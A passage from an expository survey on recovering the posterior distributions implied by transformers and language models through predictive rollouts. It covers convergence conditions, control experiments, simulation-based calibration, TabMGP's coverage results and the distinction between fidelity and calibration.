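Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, allow the prediction to shift a little at each step. Given the first n observations, the distributions of the next observation and the one after it can differ by at most ξₙ in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the expected sum of the ξₙ is finite, the predictions converge, and observations far along the sequence behave almost as if they were exchangeable. Leisen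 and colleagues prove convergence under a similar condition that lets the bound vary with the event.

A simple example is a predictor that draws each new value from a normal distribution centred on the average so far, with a fixed variance σ². It is not Bayesian, because its variance leaves out uncertainty about the mean. Given the first n values, the next value has variance σ², but the one after it has variance σ² × (1 + 1/(n+1)²), because the next value shifts the average. Battiston and Cappello show that ξₙ is at most 1.5/(n+1)², whose sum over n is finite.

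The limiting distribution in this example is close to the Bayesian one. The final mean has a variance of σ² times the sum of 1/t² over all later steps t. After 100 observations, this variance is 0.00995σ², compared with 0.01σ² for the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior. After four observations, the standard deviation is about 6% smaller than the Bayesian one.

The martingale property guarantees that the current prediction equals the average of the limiting belief, but under the weaker condition the two can differ by as much as the sum of the remaining ξₙ. In the normal example after 100 observations, this sum is at most 0.015, so no event's probability can shift by more than that. For Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, a few large early shifts would not prevent convergence, but they could leave the limit far from the model's initial prediction.

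Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, prove that a limiting distribution exists under a different assumption. Their result does not require the martingale property, but it does require each rollout to behave like a stationary process whose long-run frequencies settle down. They then ask how much bias a predictor can have. In their example, the predictor tracks the mean and variance of normal data but adds an amount cₜ to both when it generates the value after step t. A limit exists if this sum is finite:

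Σ (cₜ/t + |cₜ₊₁ − cₜ|)

The first term arises because a new value has a weight of about 1/t in the running average, so a bias of cₜ shifts the average by about cₜ/t. The total shift in the mean is the sum of these shifts. The table gives this total for rollouts that start from 100 observations with a variance of 1, where the posterior standard deviation of the mean is about 0.1.

| Bias at step t | Total shift in the mean | Shift in posterior standard deviations |
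|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1/√t | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.1 at every step | 0.23 after 900 generated values, 0.46 after 9,900, and still growing | No limit |

A constant bias makes the sum infinite, and there is no limit because the mean keeps growing with the logarithm of the rollout's length. The infinite sum alone would not rule out a limit, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

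The middle row is the most worrying because the rollouts converge to the wrong distribution. Frazier and Wang simulated this case and found that the resulting distribution missed the observed mean and variance. Starting from more data would not help, because with n observations the shift is about 2/√n and the posterior standard deviation is about 1/√n, so the error stays at two standard deviations. Frazier and Wang also show that coverage suffers when bias distorts the distribution's width.

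For a coin, the frequency of ones in a rollout can converge even if the predictions have a constant bias, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A predictor that always adds a little to the observed frequency of ones will eventually generate only ones, so every rollout will converge to a frequency of 1 whatever the data were. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B also drifted upward over 1,000 flips. A finite rollout cannot prove that the remaining shifts have a finite sum, but it does show how far the average has already moved. If that movement is a large fraction of the recovered standard deviation, the centre of the recovered posterior depends on the rollout length the researcher chose.

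## Testing the recovery method where the right answer is known

Nobody can observe a language model's implied posterior, so a strange result may come from the model or from the recovery method. A control experiment helps separate the two. The researcher applies the method to predictors whose correct posterior is known before applying it, with the same settings, to the language model.

### Exact predictors as controls

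For the coin, the simplest control replaces the language model with the formula for exact Bayesian prediction under a flat prior. The correct posterior for the 32 flips is Beta(6,28), so any difference between it and the recovered posterior comes from the method. The researcher then repeats the recovery on a transformer trained on coins with biases drawn from the flat prior. Its predictions only approximate the formula, and any further difference comes from the errors in those predictions.

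Suppose the method recovers a standard deviation of 0.062 for the formula, 0.058 for the trained transformer and 0.100 for a language model. The correct value under the flat prior is 0.064, so the method introduces an error of 0.002 and the transformer adds another 0.004. The correct value for the language model is unknown, but a method error of 0.002 is too small to explain the difference between 0.064 and 0.100.

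But the method's error can depend on the posterior. For example, truncating a rollout makes the Beta(6,28) posterior too narrow but can make a posterior from a strong prior too wide. So a more relevant control is an exact Bayesian whose posterior resembles the one recovered from the language model. If the method distorts that posterior, it has probably distorted the language model's too.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* makes this comparison for recovered priors. It plots the exact prior alongside one recovered from rollouts of the exact Bayesian rule and one recovered from rollouts of a trained transformer. Each recovery used 5,000 rollouts of 2,000 observations. For a coin with a flat prior, rollouts of that length would make the recovered prior's standard deviation only 0.05% too large, and the Monte Carlo error would be below 1%. Any clear gap between the two recovered curves would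 therefore come from the transformer.

The same control would reveal the width problem in AutoElicit without any calls to a language model. A researcher would apply the procedure to a simulated Bayesian regression and compare the spread of the fits with the posterior built into the simulator.

Many models have no formula for the posterior, so the reference has to come from another algorithm. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to output parameter samples directly for several kinds of model, including generalised linear models such as linear and logistic regression. The samples were very similar to reference samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method of drawing samples from a posterior with a stated prior and likelihood.

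Training on a known prior does not guarantee accurate predictions. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small transformers to classify points from two normal distributions, using labelled examples in the context. When the distributions differed in variance, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.0% for an oracle that knew the true parameters. When they differed in mean, accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 84.6% for the oracle. Part of each gap is unavoidable, because a model cannot learn the parameters exactly from the examples in its context.

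Accuracy can also hide errors in the probabilities. In the variance task, the transformer's logits put the points in almost the same order as the correct log-likelihood ratios (rank correlation 0.98), but the ordinary correlation between the logits and those ratios was only 0.60. This mismatch hardly affects classification, which depends on which side of a threshold each point falls, but it matters for a recovery method, which uses the probabilities themselves.

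### Three families of tasks

Aswadi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of rollouts on transformers with known training priors. Besides the coin, they used three families of tasks:

| | Balls from an urn | Linear regression | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent parameter | Proportions of 12 colours | 8 coefficients | Transition probabilities between 10 states |
| Free values to recover | 11 | 8 | 90 |
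| Weights in the transformer | about 118,000 | about 3.5 million | about 100,000 |
| Observations per training sequence | 255 | 64 pairs | 1,023 |
| Observations in the test prompt | 16 | 8 pairs | 8 |

For each family, they drew M tasks from a continuous prior and trained a transformer only on sequences from those tasks. M, the task diversity, ranged from 1 to 65,536 for regression. The training data therefore have two candidate priors. The "memorizing" prior gives equal probability to the M training tasks and zero to everything else, and the "generalizing" prior is the original continuous one.

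The two priors can lead to similar predictions but very different posteriors. Suppose a transformer was trained on coins with biases of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After 5 ones in 32 flips, the memorizing posterior assigns probability 0.78 to a bias of 0.1, 0.22 to 0.3, and almost none to 0.6. It predicts a one with probability 0.143. The generalizing posterior is the smooth Beta(6,28) distribution, which predicts a one with probability 0.176.

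Aswadi and colleagues measured the distance from the recovered posterior to each candidate in two ways. One was the squared energy distance, which is the numerator of the energy statistic described earlier. Without the denominator, the measure is not capped at 1 and depends on the scale of the parameters, so its values cannot be compared across the three families.

The other measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both sets of draws onto a random direction, sorts each set, and averages the absolute differences between values of the same rank. If the projected draws are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in one set and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 in the other, the distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1. Aswadi and colleagues averaged this distance over 100 directions.

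The method worked well when there were few training tasks. With eight tasks for urns and regression and four for Markov chains, the recovered priors matched the memorizing prior. The recovered posteriors also matched the memorizing posterior for prompts from the training tasks, though less closely for Markov chains. The rollouts reproduced a distribution concentrated on a few points, which is good evidence for the method because one that captured only the mean could not do this.

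The exception was regression prompts with coefficients from outside the eight training tasks, where the recovered posterior matched neither candidate. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have an implied posterior that differs from both, or that its predictions on unfamiliar data may not satisfy the conditions that make rollouts valid, in which case the recovered distribution is not a posterior. Running the method on an exact predictor would measure the sampling error but could not show which explanation is right, because both concern the trained network.

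### Why the implied prior can differ from the training prior

As task diversity increased, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior towards the generalizing one in all three families. Earlier researchers had found this shift, called the task-diversity threshold, in transformers' predictions for regression. The shift is surprising because the training data contains only the M tasks, so an ideal learner would use the memorizing prior no matter how large M was.

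A real transformer has limited training and capacity. The largest Markov chain experiment had 2,048 tasks with 90 free values each, about 184,000 in total, which is more than the network's number of weights. Capacity alone is a less convincing explanation for regression, where the network had 3.5 million weights for about 524,000 coefficients. The benefit of memorising also shrinks as the number of tasks, M, grows. For regression, the average squared energy distance between the two priors is about 3.88/M, which is 0.48 for 8 tasks and 0.004 for 1,024. With many tasks, a network that learned the simpler continuous rule would therefore lose little predictive accuracy.

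The implied prior can also change during training. With an intermediate number of training tasks (32 for urns and regression, 8 for Markov chains), the recovered posterior first approached the generalizing posterior and later moved to the memorizing one, a pattern called transient generalization. Two copies of the same network trained on the same data can therefore have different implied priors if their training stops at different times.

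These findings complicate the use of trained transformers as controls. A network trained on many tasks would be close to the generalizing posterior. A researcher who took the training prior as the reference might then blame the recovery method for a gap that came from the network, even if the recovery was correct.

Another problem is that the threshold in the urn experiments appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the network's predictions within the 16-ball prompts. Aswadi and colleagues say that the network's predictions are closer to the memorizing predictions early in a sequence. But the rollouts continue to 255 balls. If the early predictions fit one prior and the later ones fit another, the network has no single implied posterior, and the recovered one may mostly describe how the network predicts late in a sequence.

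### Simulation-based calibration

A single dataset with a known parameter is a poor test of a recovery method. In the earlier example, where the flips were unrepresentative of the coin's bias of 0.30, a posterior twice as wide as the correct one would have seemed more successful. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, by Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), makes the same point and proposes a test that averages over many parameters.

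For the coin, the test draws a bias from the prior, simulates 32 flips with that bias, and recovers a posterior from the flips. It then counts how many posterior draws lie below the true bias. Suppose the true bias is 0.30 and the method returns nine draws:

0.09, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.21, 0.24, 0.31

Eight of the nine draws are below the true bias of 0.30, so its rank is 8. The rank can be any whole number from 0 to 9. The researcher repeats the procedure with many new biases and datasets. If the posteriors are correct, each rank should occur 10% of the time. This is because, given the flips, the true bias and the nine draws all come from the same distribution, so the true bias is equally likely to have any position among them.

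The pattern of the ranks helps identify an error. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the draws too often and the ranks pile up at both ends. If the posteriors are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle. If the posteriors are too low, high ranks are too common. For example, rollouts of 32 flips make the coin's posterior only 72% as wide as it should be, so ranks 0 and 9 would each occur about 16% of the time, assuming roughly normal posteriors.

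The test needs the prior that the predictor uses. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each parameter value. Suppose a predictor updates exactly from a Beta(1,11) prior, but the researcher draws biases from the flat prior. For a coin with a bias of 0.5 that gives 16 ones in 32 flips, the predictor's correct posterior has a mean of 0.386 and a standard deviation of 0.073. High ranks would therefore be far too common even if the recovery were perfect.

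For a language model, the researcher could instead draw parameters from the recovered prior. This would test whether the recovered prior, the model's updating and the recovered posteriors are consistent, but a failure would not show which one was wrong.

A pass can also be misleading, because a model that ignores the data always returns its prior as its posterior, which makes the ranks uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that ranking a quantity that also depends on the data detects this problem, and they recommend the likelihood. In the coin test, the researcher would calculate the probability of the observed flips under the true bias and under each of the nine draws, then rank those probabilities. If the draws came from the flat prior, the true bias would rank above all nine more than 40% of the time, instead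 of the 10% expected from a correct posterior.

Researchers already use the test for statistical models of language models' choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) ran 999 simulations to check such a model and found uniform ranks for its three parameters. It notes that checking the ranks one parameter at a time can miss errors in how the parameters vary together. The check tests the researchers' own inference, under a prior they chose, rather than a posterior implied by the language model.

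*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that starts from the observed data. For the coin, the researcher would draw a bias from the recovered posterior, simulate more flips, add them to the original 32, recover a new posterior, and rank the drawn bias against it. This avoids testing implausible biases but makes some errors harder to see. Suppose the method always returns a posterior with 72% of the correct width, and the new flips are as informative as the original posterior. Because the biases are drawn from a distribution that is already too narrow, the new posteriors would appear to have 83% of the correct width.

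### TabMGP

All these tests need a known prior or a prior taken from the model itself. Measuring coverage requires neither. Fortini and colleagues measured it for TabPFN's predicted probabilities, and Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) measured it in *TabMGP* for regression coefficients recovered from TabPFN's rollouts. At each step of a rollout, Ng, Fong and colleagues reused an input from the data so far and drew a response from TabPFN. They then fitted a linear or logistic regression to the observed and generated data.

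They propose three checks:

- Path stability measures how far the fitted coefficients move, on average, from their starting values during a rollout. This distance should level off above zero. Continued movement suggests that there is no limiting posterior or that the rollouts are too short.
- Coverage measures how often a 95% credible set contains the true coefficients.
- Contraction checks that the posterior narrows around the true coefficients as the number of observations grows.

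In most of the 30 setups, the paths stabilised within 500 steps, and the slower ones stabilised by 1,000. Stability alone is weak evidence that the posterior is right, because the distance would also level off for the biased predictors described earlier that converge to the wrong place.

The coverage test used 11 synthetic setups and 19 based on real datasets, with 100 repetitions each. For the real datasets, Ng and colleagues treated the coefficients fitted to the full dataset as the truth and drew smaller samples from it. The baselines were:

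- the Bayesian bootstrap, which generates new observations by repeating old ones
- a copula update, a formula that guarantees the martingale property
- an asymptotic method, which uses a normal distribution centred on the fitted coefficients
- a method labelled "Bayes", which uses that normal distribution as a prior and then applies a likelihood

The table counts the setups in which at least 95% of the sets contained all the true coefficients.

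| Method | Setups with at least 95% coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| TabMGP | 22 of 30 | 78% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 8 of 30 | 46% |
| Copula update | 25 of 28 | 63% |
| Asymptotic | 27 of 30 | 88% |
| Bayes | 14 of 30 | 9% |

The asymptotic method did better than TabMGP by this count, but its sets were larger in 28 of the 30 setups. TabMGP's main advantage is that it usually combined good coverage with small sets, especially on real data. Its coverage was poorest on the four synthetic classification tasks, at 78% to 91%. Coverage was 99% or 100% on the seven synthetic regressions, so those sets were probably wider than necessary.

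The method labeled "Bayes" uses the data twice, once to construct the prior and again in the likelihood, which roughly halves the variance compared with the asymptotic method. This causes some of the "Bayes" method's poor coverage, so the comparison with it is less informative than the label suggests. Ng and colleagues also ran a version with a broad prior that does not have this problem.

Ng and colleagues give two reasons for preferring TabPFN to a general language model. The first is that TabPFN's predictions do not depend on the order of the rows, while a language model's do unless the researcher averages over orders. The second is that TabPFN is trained to approximate Bayesian predictions for tables, while a language model is trained to predict text. Both reasons are plausible, and they mean that TabMGP's results are a poor guide to how rollouts from a language model would perform.

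Even TabPFN departed from the martingale property and from the weaker condition that Battiston and Cappello proposed. Ng and colleagues argue that these conditions are stricter than necessary because TabPFN still had good coverage. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to produce useful intervals rather than to recover TabPFN's implied posterior faithfully.

### When coverage falls towards zero

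Frazier and Wang show that rollouts can also produce intervals that almost always miss the truth. In their simplest example, the goal is to estimate the mean of some data, and the predictor draws new values from a normal distribution with the running mean and a variance that may be wrong. In large samples, the coverage of a 95% interval is:

coverage = 2Φ(1.96 × √(predictor's variance / true variance)) − 1

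Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula gives 95% coverage if the predictor's variance equals the true variance, 83% if it is half the true variance, and more than 99% if it is double.

In simulations with the variance halved, coverage was even lower, at 70% to 75%, probably because the less spread-out values feed back into the running variance and keep shrinking it. If the predictor always uses half the running variance, the final variance of the mean is a third of what it should be, and coverage is 74%.

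The failures were much worse when the predictor had the wrong shape. Frazier and Wang generated data from a right-skewed gamma distribution but used a normal predictor with the running mean and variance. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for three properties of the distribution.

| Observations | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.5% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| 200 | 95.5% | 10.5% | 36.0% |
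| 500 | 93.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% |

The gamma distribution has a mean of 1 and a median of 0.84, but a normal distribution's median equals its mean, so the rollouts' medians centre near 1 as the rollouts lengthen. More data narrow the intervals for the median without moving them towards 0.84, so coverage gets worse. The intervals for the mean remain reliable because they depend only on the mean and variance, which the predictor gets right.

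These results are compatible with TabMGP's success. TabPFN can represent many shapes of distribution, and Frazier and Wang's theory suggests choosing a predictor flexible enough to match the data. But the theory also implies that good coverage for one quantity is little evidence of good coverage for another, so a language model's rollouts could give reliable intervals for a mean but not for a percentile.

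To detect such problems, Frazier and Wang propose a predictive check. The researcher generates many datasets of the same size as the real one, calculates a summary of each, and finds the proportion u with a summary at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is:

p = 2 × min(u, 1 − u)

A small value means the predictor rarely produces data like the real data. With skewness as the summary, the check rejected the normal predictor for 99% to 100% of the gamma datasets but under 5% of the normal ones. With variance as the summary, it never rejected the predictor, because the predictor copies the variance of the data. The researcher must therefore choose a summary that could reveal an error in the quantity of interest.

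Frazier and Wang also applied the check to a trial of 2,139 patients with HIV. A regression with normal errors reproduced the centre of the data but not the largest errors (p < 0.0001). A regression using the Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values, reproduced both.

### Fidelity and calibration

Coverage and predictive checks compare a recovered posterior with the world. They measure calibration rather than fidelity, which is how closely the recovered posterior matches the model's implied one. Even a perfect recovery will have poor coverage if the model's beliefs are wrong.

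Suppose a language model updates exactly from a Beta(50,50) prior, which strongly favours nearly fair coins. After k ones in 32 flips, its posterior is Beta(50+k, 82−k). The table shows how often the true bias falls within the 95% interval from a perfect recovery of that posterior, and how often it falls within the 95% interval from a calculation that ignores the language model and applies Bayes' rule from a flat prior.

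| Coins in the test | Perfect recovery | Flat-prior calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All have a bias of 0.2 | 0% | 95% |
| All have a bias of 0.5 | almost 100% | 95% |
| Biases drawn from Beta(50,50) | 95% | about 95% |

On coins with a bias of 0.2, the perfect recovery's interval never contains the true bias, because even 32 zeros would leave the interval above 0.2. The flat-prior calculation has excellent coverage but uses no information about the language model. A researcher who chose a recovery method by its coverage on these coins would therefore reject the one that correctly recovers the model's implied posterior.

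Coverage can help test fidelity when the parameters come from the model's own prior, as in the last row. A perfect recovery from a Bayesian model must then have the stated coverage, which is the principle behind simulation-based calibration. But the flat-prior calculation also passes, because intervals can have the stated coverage and still be wider than the model's beliefs imply. For a balanced set of flips, its intervals are nearly twice as wide as those beliefs imply. Comparing the full distribution with a known reference would reveal the difference, as Aswadi and colleagues could do with their transformers.
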